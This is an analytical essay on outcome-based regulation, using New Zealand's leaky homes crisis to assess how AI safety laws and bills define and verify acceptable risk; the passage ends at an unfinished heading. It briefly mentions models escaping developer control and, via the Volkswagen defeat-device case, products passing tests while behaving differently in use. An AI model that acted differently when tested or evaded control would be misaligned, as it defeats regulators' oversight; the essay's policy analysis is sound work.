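# Outcome-based AI safety rules and the capacity to verify them: lessons from New Zealand's leaky homes

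## Outcome-based rules and New Zealand's leaky homes

An outcome-based rule sets a result that a person or company must achieve and lets them choose the means. Building regulators call such rules "performance-based". New Zealand adopted a performance-based building law in the early 1990s, and over roughly the next decade its construction industry built tens of thousands of houses and apartments that let in rain and trapped it. Councils and private certifiers approved these buildings as complying with the law, and the timber inside the walls rotted. New Zealanders call this the leaky homes crisis. Lawmakers writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice between setting a result and prescribing the means.

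### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule states the materials, methods or steps that a regulated party must use. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in a presentation on regulatory design, gives the example "Install a particular type of valve". An inspector can check compliance by looking at the valve, but whoever wrote the rule is responsible for whether the valve prevents accidents.

An outcome-based rule sets a required result and leaves the regulated party to work out how to achieve it. *Building Code and handbooks*, a guide from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which now runs New Zealand's building regulation, gives the example of daylight in a bedroom. The law specifies how much natural light the room must have, and the owner may provide it with one large window, two small ones or a skylight. Someone still has to check that enough light comes in, but that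 takes only a meter or a short calculation.

A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. Food hygiene law often works this way. A restaurant has to work out how its kitchen could make customers ill, set its own controls, such as fridge temperatures, and keep a log showing that staff apply them. The inspector reads the plan and the log, but both can be in order even when the food is unsafe.

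Real laws mix these forms, which can be hard to tell apart. A rule that a driver must be able to see the road at night differs little from a rule that a car must have headlights. Christopher Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), a survey for the British government, found that regulators rarely use either a pure goal or a pure set of detailed rules. They commonly supplement a goal with guidance or with a "safe harbour", a set course of action that counts as compliance. New Zealand's Building Code was a hybrid of this sort.

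In Decker's account, the choice between detailed rules and goals still matters because it determines who is responsible. A regulator that writes detailed rules is responsible for whether they work. If it sets a goal instead, the firm has to judge how to meet it, and the regulator needs a different kind of expertise to enforce it. Governments had reasons to accept this, since detailed codes can hold back new techniques and teach people to follow steps without understanding them. Decker cites the US presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, which concluded that regulation had created "rule-following automatons".

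### How the Building Code worked

New Zealand's reform took more than a decade. According to the economist Brent Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the industry began to complain of heavy-handed control in the late 1970s, the government set up a review office in 1982, and a Building Industry Commission report laid out the new regime in 1988. Legislators passed the Building Act in December 1991, and the new Building Code came into force on 1 January 1993. Their purpose was economic, as they expected builders with more freedom to find better and cheaper methods, which would benefit the wider economy. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

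New Zealand's *Building Act 1991* also created a national regulator, the Building Industry Authority (BIA), with up to eight members appointed by a minister. The BIA approved guidance documents, ruled on disputes, accredited products and could review councils' work. Councils still checked plans and buildings, but private building certifiers approved by the BIA could now compete with them for the work.

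The Code has 38 technical clauses on matters such as structure, fire and moisture. Nearly all of them have the same three levels, set out in MBIE's *How the Building Code works*. The objective is the social purpose, the functional requirement is what the building must do to serve that purpose, and the performance criteria are the standard it must meet in doing so. The relevant clause for leaky homes is E2, on external moisture. In the Department of Building and Housing's *E2 External Moisture* (2007), its objective is to protect people from illness or injury that external moisture could cause, and its functional requirement is that buildings adequately resist the entry and accumulation of that moisture. In the 1990s, its main performance clause required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage.

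None of these levels mentions eaves, cladding or timber. Councils could not make up for this by demanding a better result, because the 1991 Act barred anyone from holding a builder to performance criteria stricter than the Code's unless another Act specifically provided for it.

A designer had two main routes to approval. An acceptable solution is an officially published design that specifies materials and construction details and counts as meeting the Code. MBIE's *Different ways to comply with the Building Code* explains that, under the present system, nobody has to use an acceptable solution, but a council must approve a design that follows one. An alternative solution is any other design, and the council approves it if the evidence gives "reasonable grounds" to believe the building will meet the Code. That evidence might be a test result, an expert's opinion or a comparison with an official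 design.

An official can check an acceptable solution by comparing one drawing with another, but checking an alternative solution requires predicting whether an unfamiliar wall will keep its frame dry for years. At the end of construction, the council or certifier issued a code compliance certificate, the formal record that the finished building met the Code.

### Why the houses rotted

Buildings have always let in some water. *Weathertightness*, the Department of Building and Housing's guide for people who diagnose leaking buildings, summarises how a sound wall copes with it as deflection, drainage, drying and durability. Deflection keeps most of the rain away from the vulnerable parts of a wall. Eaves shelter the wall, and flashings, thin strips of metal or other waterproof material, steer water away from joints and window edges. Drainage removes the water that gets past, usually down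 a cavity, a narrow gap between the cladding and the frame. Air moving through the cavity dries the wall. Durability means that the materials can stand some wetting before they decay, which for New Zealand's pine framing depended largely on chemical treatment.

The typical leaky home was weak on all four. From the mid-1990s buyers, especially in the big cities, began to favour a "Mediterranean" style with flush plaster walls, parapets, solid-sided balconies and no eaves. They liked it partly because it was fashionable and partly because a house without eaves can be larger on the same plot. But New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and much of its heavy rain comes with winds that drive water into cracks and joints.

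Builders covered timber frames with "monolithic" cladding, a continuous plastered or coated skin of fibre cement, stucco or polystyrene. The skin is rigid, but the frame shrinks as it dries and flexes in wind and earthquakes, so the sealed joints open, "sometimes surprisingly quickly", according to an official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002). The inquiry also found windows and doors with minimal flashings or none, and a widespread lack of understanding in the trade of why a wall needs them.

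A small gap does limited harm in a wall that can drain. Older construction assumed that some rain would get through and gave it a way out, which Hunn and colleagues called a "second line of defence". In these houses, builders had commonly fixed the cladding straight to the frame with no cavity, so the wall trapped the water. From 1995 the frame was also often untreated timber, which the rules by then allowed, and fungus grows in damp pine inside a closed wall. The inquiry's members saw houses in which substantial parts of the framing had rotted out within two years of construction. Their first recommendation was a public warning that cantilevered balconies on untreated timber might collapse.

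No one product explains this. According to the Department of Building and Housing, assessors usually trace a leak to a combination of faults. The houses that stayed dry support this explanation. Hunn and colleagues noted that companies building standard houses in volume, with long-established designs and details, generally escaped the problem, although they worked under the same Code. Builders told the inquiry that restoring flashings and drainage would add little to the cost of a new house.

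### The inquiry, the new Act and the repair bill

The Building Industry Authority (BIA) set up the inquiry in February 2002, after industry bodies raised concerns and the press reported on leaking buildings. The chair was Don Hunn, a former head of New Zealand's public service (BIA, *Leaking Buildings*, 2002). The other members were Ian Bond, a civil engineer, and David Kernohan, an architect. They delivered a report with twenty recommendations on 31 August 2002, and completed a section on the Building Act and its administration later that year.

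Hunn and colleagues had little data on the scale of the problem. Their best evidence came from Prendos, an Auckland firm that surveyed and repaired buildings. It had inspected 287 dwellings for prospective buyers and found that about 60 per cent let in an unacceptable amount of moisture. Critics called the sample unrepresentative, and it did include houses from before the 1920s as well as new ones. National statistics gave a better idea of how many new homes might be at risk, since about 41 per cent of them had monolithic cladding. Hunn and colleagues concluded that the country should act at once and measure the extent of the problem at the same time.

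Parliament passed a law in 2002 to help owners pursue claims, and replaced the Building Act in 2004. Under the new Act, a council must be accredited for its technical competence, resources and procedures before it may approve building work. Private firms may also apply for accreditation, but none held it when Layton wrote some years later. The Department of Building and Housing replaced the BIA. The department's *Approved Document for New Zealand Building Code External Moisture Clause E2* (2004) gave designers a new acceptable solution for moisture, with a scoring system for a wall's risk of leaking and designs for drained cavities. The Code has remained performance-based.

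MBIE's *Weathertight homes* describes a "perfect storm" of the change to performance-based rules, the loss of the apprenticeship system, a fashion for Mediterranean-style houses and a building boom. It dates most of the affected buildings to between 1994 and 2004.

The Department of Building and Housing commissioned the fullest estimate of the damage from the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the minister for building released it in December 2009, according to the broadcaster RNZ's *Leaky homes report reveals problem is bigger* (2009). PwC estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings built from 1992 to 2008 had weathertightness failures. Its consensus figure was 42,000, and it put the cost of dealing with those at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, including legal and other transaction costs, or roughly NZ$270,000 per dwelling. The range is wide because the experts disagreed.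 The top figure came from a panel that included homeowners' representatives and building surveyors, and PwC called it "the extreme view", according to *Weathertightness*, an article in the trade magazine Building Today.

Layton warns against reading the NZ$11.3 billion repair bill as the net cost of the 1991 reform. The bill comes to about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and its present value at the time of the reform was lower still because owners would pay it over many years. Calculating the net cost would also mean excluding repairs for leaks that would have happened under the old rules and subtracting whatever the country gained from cheaper or better building. Layton thinks it conceivable, but no more than that, that the reform's benefits exceeded its costs. The repair bill does show that a great many households were living in, or paying to repair, houses that did not meet legal requirements.

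### Latent defects and silent failure

Latent defects and silent failures help explain how so many houses could fail before anyone stopped the problem. A latent defect is a fault that has not yet shown itself. A window without flashings is a latent defect from the day the builders leave, even if it has not rained yet. A silent failure occurs when records show compliance but the actual result falls short of the required outcome. In a leaky home, the defect came first, and it became a silent failure when the house was certified as compliant.

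Not every leaky house fits the definition. Hunn and colleagues heard of a large number of homes, perhaps many thousands, whose owners had moved in without ever obtaining a code compliance certificate. Unlike the file on a certified house, the file on one of these homes was incomplete, which would have given an official who looked at it a reason to ask questions.

Inspecting the house again would not have helped much either. The Department of Building and Housing warns assessors that damage is usually hidden. Its diagnostic procedure starts with asking occupants what they remember and checking for stains, sagging ceilings and musty smells. Assessors then use moisture meters, which can give falsely reassuring readings, before cutting holes in the wall and taking timber samples. Hunn and colleagues warned that measuring the problem scientifically might involve some destructive testing, though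 they saw merit in a proposal to survey 400 houses using intrusive but non-destructive methods. Owners worried that any testing would be intrusive and would suggest their property had problems, while builders feared liability. Judged by its certificates, the system gave little cause for alarm in the late 1990s.

An AI system can also have a fault that its developer has not found, even when its paperwork is in order. This resemblance does not show that outcome-based rules would fail for AI, or even that they were to blame for New Zealand's leaky homes. Hunn and colleagues found "not sufficient evidence" to blame the performance-based philosophy, and they stressed that most buildings under the Code were weathertight. Something other than the form of the rule determined which houses leaked. The question for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and for the officials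 who have to check them, is therefore under which conditions outcome-based rules would again let failures go undetected while the records were in order.

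## Which AI safety rules state an outcome

New Zealand's Building Code required walls to resist moisture adequately, and the law made a council or private certifier decide whether each house met that requirement. Few AI safety rules do both. Most of the laws and bills current in December 2026 are management-based rules, which require a company to write down how it will control a risk and then do what it wrote. They usually add a duty to publish. Where these texts do require a result, they tend to describe it with an adjective such as "acceptable", "adequate" or "appropriate". In several of these laws, someone who works for the company that built an AI model decides what the adjective means for that model.

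### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the Building Code. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Neither article gives a figure, and Article 9 does not specify who judges. For most high-risk systems the provider does, because the Act lets providers carry out their own assessment before sale. National authorities can inspect a system later and order corrections.

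The Act also has a counterpart to New Zealand's acceptable solution. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the high-risk duties, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses its own methods has to demonstrate compliance another way. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly for that reason. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for free-standing systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Without the standards, every provider would have had to demonstrate compliance its own way, like a New Zealand designer proposing an alternative solution.

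Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 applies to the models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

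The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Developers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance. Those that do not, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. These two routes resemble New Zealand's, but an acceptable solution there was a design with materials and dimensions, while the Code mostly requires a document. Signatories must write a safety framework that sets out the risks they test for and what they will do about them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code's requirement for a "high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures" in an outline of such a framework, annotated with the legal origin of each part.

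The Code does include something like a required result. A developer that signs it must set and justify criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The Commission's AI Office can object to the criteria, but it starts from the ones the developer chose.

### State laws in the United States

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten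 matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards the developer will then apply, the security of its model files and the risks from its internal use of a model.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is why METR describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

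Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If it releases a model before finishing the test, it has broken the law. A company that promises only to take expert advice into account could take the advice, release an equally dangerous model, and still comply with its framework. The law still requires the second company to publish summaries of its risk assessments, forbids it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and gives it 30 days to publish and justify any material change to its framework. Readers can therefore see that a framework is weak and may embarrass the company over it, but no official has the job of rejecting it.

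California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It contained an outcome-based rule that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's RAISE Act contained a ban on release similar to SB 1047's when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but later amendments removed the ban.

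New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Lawmakers had passed it when the Washington Examiner published *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the governor signed it later, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

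In the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal regulation, argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. That is a fair description of the three state laws, but less fair to the EU's rules, which at least contain the word "acceptable", or to a bill already before Congress.

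### Three federal proposals

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the original FRONTIER Act to 23 July 2026. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have required large developers to write and follow a framework much like California's, with a yearly outside audit to check that they did. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their framework and practices achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

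Unusually, the bill defined the phrase. Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This is fully a required result, but a peculiar one, because it permits more danger in a more useful model if read as a comparison of expected values. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with anticipated benefits of $2 billion would pass. The definition does not specify whose estimate of the benefits counts.

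The verifiers would also have had much freedom. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department would license it after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Officials would therefore judge the verifier's methods and leave it to judge the developer. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. It could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. New Zealand might have used such a provision when builders changed how they built walls.

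Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two rival bills and describes it as the least prescriptive, because it has no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up testing of advanced models and could block dangerous ones, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

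Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations rather than government staff would do the testing, as under the revised FRONTIER Act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would not let a developer release a model because the regulator failed to respond in time.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The three had released an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards,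 and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Even under this draft, developers would write part of the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make each company propose a limit on how fast its models improve, and the government could then enforce that limit. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would start almost at once.

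The US government already stops some releases without any of these laws. According to ARI, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published that August, calls the criteria for such interventions "unspecified". Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to formalise this practice. For now, an official can refuse a developer's model, but the developer has no published result to aim for. This is nearly the reverse of its position in California.

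### Who decides what is adequate

The table compares the rules. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act because that version defines "acceptable".

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What is fixed | What the developer chooses | Who decides whether the result is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness, "acceptable" remaining risk | Methods and, without a standard, the level | Usually the provider, with authorities able to intervene later |
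| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | In force since August 2025 | Duty to test models and reduce systemic risk | Risk criteria, tests and safeguards | The developer, then the Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Topics a published framework must cover | Nearly all of the content | No official; the Attorney General enforces the framework as written |
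| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Duty to publish a framework | Nearly all of the content | No official |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Published framework, yearly audit from 2028 | Nearly all of the content | No official sets a standard of adequacy |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Framework and safeguards | A licensed private verifier, for the largest developers |
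| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | How to make the model safe enough | The regulator, relying on independent testers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards | How to meet them | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary |

Like AI law, much of ordinary law uses vague adjectives, because legislators cannot foresee every case. New Zealand's Code did so in its clause on moisture, for example. Courts give these words content over the years, and even a driver who has never read a judgment on careless driving has a rough idea of what it is. In AI, the relevant cases hardly exist yet. Nobody has a long record of models with known risks, some of which caused a catastrophe and some of which did not, from which to learn what "acceptable" should have meant. Until such a record exists, each person applying the word decides what it means.

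It therefore matters who that person is. New Zealand's councils and private certifiers often misjudged whether a design was good enough, but the law did at least require them to have reasonable grounds for approving it. California's legislature did not require anyone to judge whether a company's framework is good enough, so a silent failure, strictly speaking, can occur there only when a company secretly departs from its own framework. If the framework itself is too weak, the company's records can be accurate and the model still dangerous, without anyone having breached a legal duty.

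Binding a company to its own words also gives its lawyers a reason to keep those words vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. ARI, which campaigns for regulation, reports that over two years each of the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments". Some revisions of a framework may be improvements, because testing a model against a threshold may show that the threshold measures the wrong thing. SB 53 allows both improvements and retreats, provided the company publishes a justification, so a reader cannot tell which a revision is from the fact that it was legal.

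### Principles first, or standards first

Before any of the American laws passed, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *From Principles to Rules* how such law might develop. They place requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to detailed rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol. Detailed rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and tell developers where they stand, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not know which behaviour would serve its purpose. For each of nine safety practices, including model testing and the security of model files, Schuett and colleagues consider how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it.

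They recommended that governments begin by mandating high-level principles, while writing detailed rules where they could already do so. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers complied, and governments would "urgently build up regulatory capacity". Over time the system would probably become more rule-based. The proposal treats the outcome-based form as a starting point, whereas New Zealand's lawmakers moved away from detailed rules and expected the new freedom to last.

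Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume that risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are new, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, although their incentives do not match the public interest. Their most important assumption is that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. That may be true, since people can judge work they could not do themselves. But an assessor who lacks expertise can also be fooled, and New Zealand's checkers did badly at judging unfamiliar designs.

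The American states adopted only part of this plan. They required frameworks but stated no principle, such as "safe" or "adequate", that the frameworks had to satisfy, and they assigned no agency to closely oversee whether the practices were good enough. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of the risk from using their models internally. These give the office much less information than examining the models would.

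ARI's August blueprint would put government standards in place from the start. Each covered company would still write its own framework, addressing weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But a federal regulator would set minimum standards for an adequate framework, drawing on the companies' practice, government analysis and independent research, and would revise them on a fixed schedule. ARI argues that otherwise companies "define safety on their own terms". The blueprint does not itself say how much risk is tolerable. It makes the smaller but still important change of moving that decision from the company to a regulator.

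ARI also separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the federal standard. The state laws combine the two. Accredited private firms might eventually take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. At first, government examiners would do all the work, because ARI sees no healthy market in private verifiers. Some teams would test models against the standards, while others would supervise the companies continuously, much as the US Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to stop development or deployment until the dispute was resolved, like a New Zealand builder waiting for the council's decision.

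Both plans call for a more capable regulator, but they differ on what it can do at first. Schuett and colleagues begin with principles partly because they doubt that officials know enough to write good rules. ARI concedes that developers have the deepest expertise, yet expects the government to judge adequacy in every risk area from the outset. It argues that the eventual shortage will be of "volume, not competence", and suggests special hiring and pay powers like those of a national laboratory. It is unclear whether such powers would attract enough people away from AI companies. If they did not, ARI's standards would probably rely heavily on the companies' existing practices.

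ARI also has a ratchet. The regulator could relax a technical standard as knowledge improved, but never in a way that reduced the public's safety margin. A ratchet might have prevented New Zealand's 1990s rule change permitting untreated framing timber, but only if somebody had been able to measure how much safety the treatment provided inside walls that everyone believed were dry.

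## Whether the required outcome can be tested

An outcome is testable when it meets three conditions. First, the rule or a document attached to it must state a criterion clear enough that two competent people would usually agree on whether a result passes. Second, a method must exist for measuring the result before it does harm. Third, the measurement must predict what will happen in ordinary use. Daylight in a bedroom meets all three, because the law sets the required level, it can be measured with a meter as soon as the room is built, and the room will be about as bright in ten years unless someone builds next door.

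A method can give consistent answers and still predict nothing useful. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on using AI to sort policy documents by topic, distinguishes reliability (consistency under similar conditions) from validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed to). For example, a moisture meter that always reads too low is reliable but not valid.

### Structure and moisture in the same Code

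In New Zealand, the same councils and certifiers checked the same houses against Building Code clauses of very different precision. For clause B1, on structure, the official documents offered highly prescriptive acceptable solutions and detailed criteria for verification methods, which are the official tests and calculations a designer can use to show that some other design complies. Clause E2, on moisture, used the phrase "undue dampness", and its verification method for the windows, doors and cladding of houses was nine lines long, most of which referred to a single test standard. Hunn and colleagues, who carried out the 2002 inquiry, concluded that the method in effect relied on the phrase "undue dampness" alone.

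Officials put more effort into checking requirements that had clearer criteria. People who spoke to the inquiry described E2 and the Code's durability clause as so vague that officials avoided them, while the checking of drawings and sites shifted towards structure and similar subjects. Hunn and colleagues also listed among the causes that weathertightness had fewer criteria and less guidance than structural integrity, and that designers and builders paid it less attention. Approvals followed a similar pattern, since an official needs to be able to say which requirement a wall fails in order to refuse it. Designers complained that it was hard to get councils to approve alternative solutions, but the inquiry found that for cladding it had in most cases become too easy.

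The acceptable solution for moisture did little to fill the gap. An architect recalls in Building Today that the original version only nominally covered three types of wall cladding and did not effectively cover windows. It accepted proprietary seals and sealants for weatherproofing joints, and Hunn and colleagues found that builders widely treated this as an adequate minimum, whatever the rest of the wall was like.

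The architect nevertheless thinks the Code was clear enough, and writes that "not one leaky building complied" with it. That is hard to dispute, since a rotten frame has visibly suffered undue dampness. But that evidence appears only after the damage has occurred. On the day of approval, the official had only a drawing and no agreed way to judge from it whether the building would suffer undue dampness.

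The nine lines accepted an existing weathertightness test, set out in the joint Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4284. BRANZ, the building industry's research association, had carried out about 26 appraisals of cladding systems, and councils came to accept these technical opinions as proof of compliance. The inquiry knew of no specific testing for weather penetration behind the appraisals, and those it reviewed did not list the standard even in their bibliographies. So a lack of methods cannot be the whole explanation. It is also not certain that the test would have predicted much. Many leaks came from joints that opened as frames dried and moved, or from poor work on site, and testing a carefully built sample in a laboratory might have revealed neither problem.

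Structure and moisture also differed in ways unrelated to how the clauses were drafted. Engineers' training covered structure and building services but tended to leave out weathertightness, and BRANZ recorded little scientific work on weathertightness over the previous twenty years. Work on structure had begun much earlier, since New Zealand set up its standards body after the Napier earthquake of 1931, according to the Building Today architect. Officials writing the structural documents could draw on decades of agreed engineering, but those writing the moisture documents may not have known what number to put in.

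The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that officials drift towards checking whatever they can settle. It does not show that stricter wording in E2 would have kept the houses dry. It also rests on confidential interviews, and the inquiry did not report how many hours inspectors spent on each clause.

Even the well-tested structural clause depended on the badly tested moisture clause, because a frame that met the structural criteria on paper would keep meeting them only while it stayed dry. Rotting timber loses its strength, which is why the inquiry feared that balconies would collapse.

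### "Satisfied on reasonable grounds"

The 1991 Act required an official to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building would comply, not to know that its walls would keep water out. Hunn and colleagues noted that, beyond this, no rule made any particular inspection compulsory. They found little evidence that officials looked at walls just before the cladding went on, the last point at which the flashings were easy to see. They were told that inspection fees were too low to pay for it. Some councils had begun to inspect at that stage and to require drawings of the flashings, but the drawings were generally generic, and only a skilled inspector could have used them to predict where a complicated building would leak.

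Lawyers advised councils that a product appraisal should count as reasonable grounds, but in many cases the inquiry disagreed. Its final section, which the journalist Andrew Laxon excerpted for the New Zealand Herald, described the documents on moisture and durability as "exceedingly light on detail" and without "any objective or quantitative guidance". It also judged that inspection practice fell short of what "satisfied on reasonable grounds" required. More than ten years after Parliament passed the Act, it recommended that the BIA and inspectors spell out more precisely what the phrase meant.

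Laxon's excerpts also describe how legislators dropped waterproofing standards that the commission behind the reform had proposed to prevent "the deterioration of building materials". The inquiry thought these standards could have made a difference. They would have directed checkers' attention to the timber. The objective of E2 was to protect people from illness or injury, and a house can rot for a long time before it makes anyone ill.

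Under the structure clause, an official could compare a calculation with the published criteria, and a match counted as reasonable grounds. Under the moisture clause, officials had nothing similar to compare, so they relied on their own confidence, and some manufacturers laid out their trade literature to resemble an official appraisal. The word "acceptable" in the EU's AI Act creates the same difficulty wherever no technical standard defines it.

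### What Coglianese thinks such rules need

According to *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead 2003), which summarises a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, outcome-based rules depend on an agency's ability to "specify, measure, and monitor performance". *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) warns that such rules can work poorly, and create problems of their own, where an agency cannot do these things adequately. A test needs a specified criterion and a method of measurement. Monitoring after approval is how a regulator finds out that the test predicted badly.

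The workshop distinguished loose criteria from tight ones. A loose rule might require a railway to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require them to be at least three feet away. The tight rule is easy to check with a tape measure, but choosing the distance requires research on how it affects fires. Without that research, compliance would be easy to establish but might have little effect on fires. A regulator that had written a maximum moisture reading into E2 without supporting research would have run the same risk.

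Outcomes are even harder to test when the aim is to prevent a rare disaster. An instrument in a chimney can measure pollution continuously, but a regulator has to rely on predictions to judge the risk of a nuclear meltdown. The models behind such predictions cannot cover every scenario, and they include assumptions about, for example, how people react to a fire alarm. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own data in the most favourable way without lying. As the models become more complicated, fewer people outside the firm can challenge them. The participants suggested that prescriptive rules might be better where the danger is great and existing technology is known to work. They mostly favoured outcome-based rules in other settings, but they knew of little evidence for that preference, and Coglianese and Nash could not find any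 systematic study comparing the two kinds of rule.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a product passing a test without meeting the rule's goal. The US had a numerical limit on nitrogen oxide emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a laboratory test for it. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the company programmed its engines to meet the limit on laboratory equipment and to switch to another mode afterwards. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the limit. This went undetected for nearly seven years, and the company faced a judgment of $14.7 billion.

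American law already banned "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out. The EPA had also seen the trick before. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines tuned them to pass at the speeds and loads used in the official test, and the trucks released more than a million tons of excess nitrogen oxides on long open-road journeys. Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules are only as effective as the tests behind them, and that regulators must keep looking for evasion.

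A test can miss its purpose even when no one cheats. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults could not easily open them either, and some left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. Regulators corrected both rules only after seeing what happened in use.

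### Serious help for a weapon-maker

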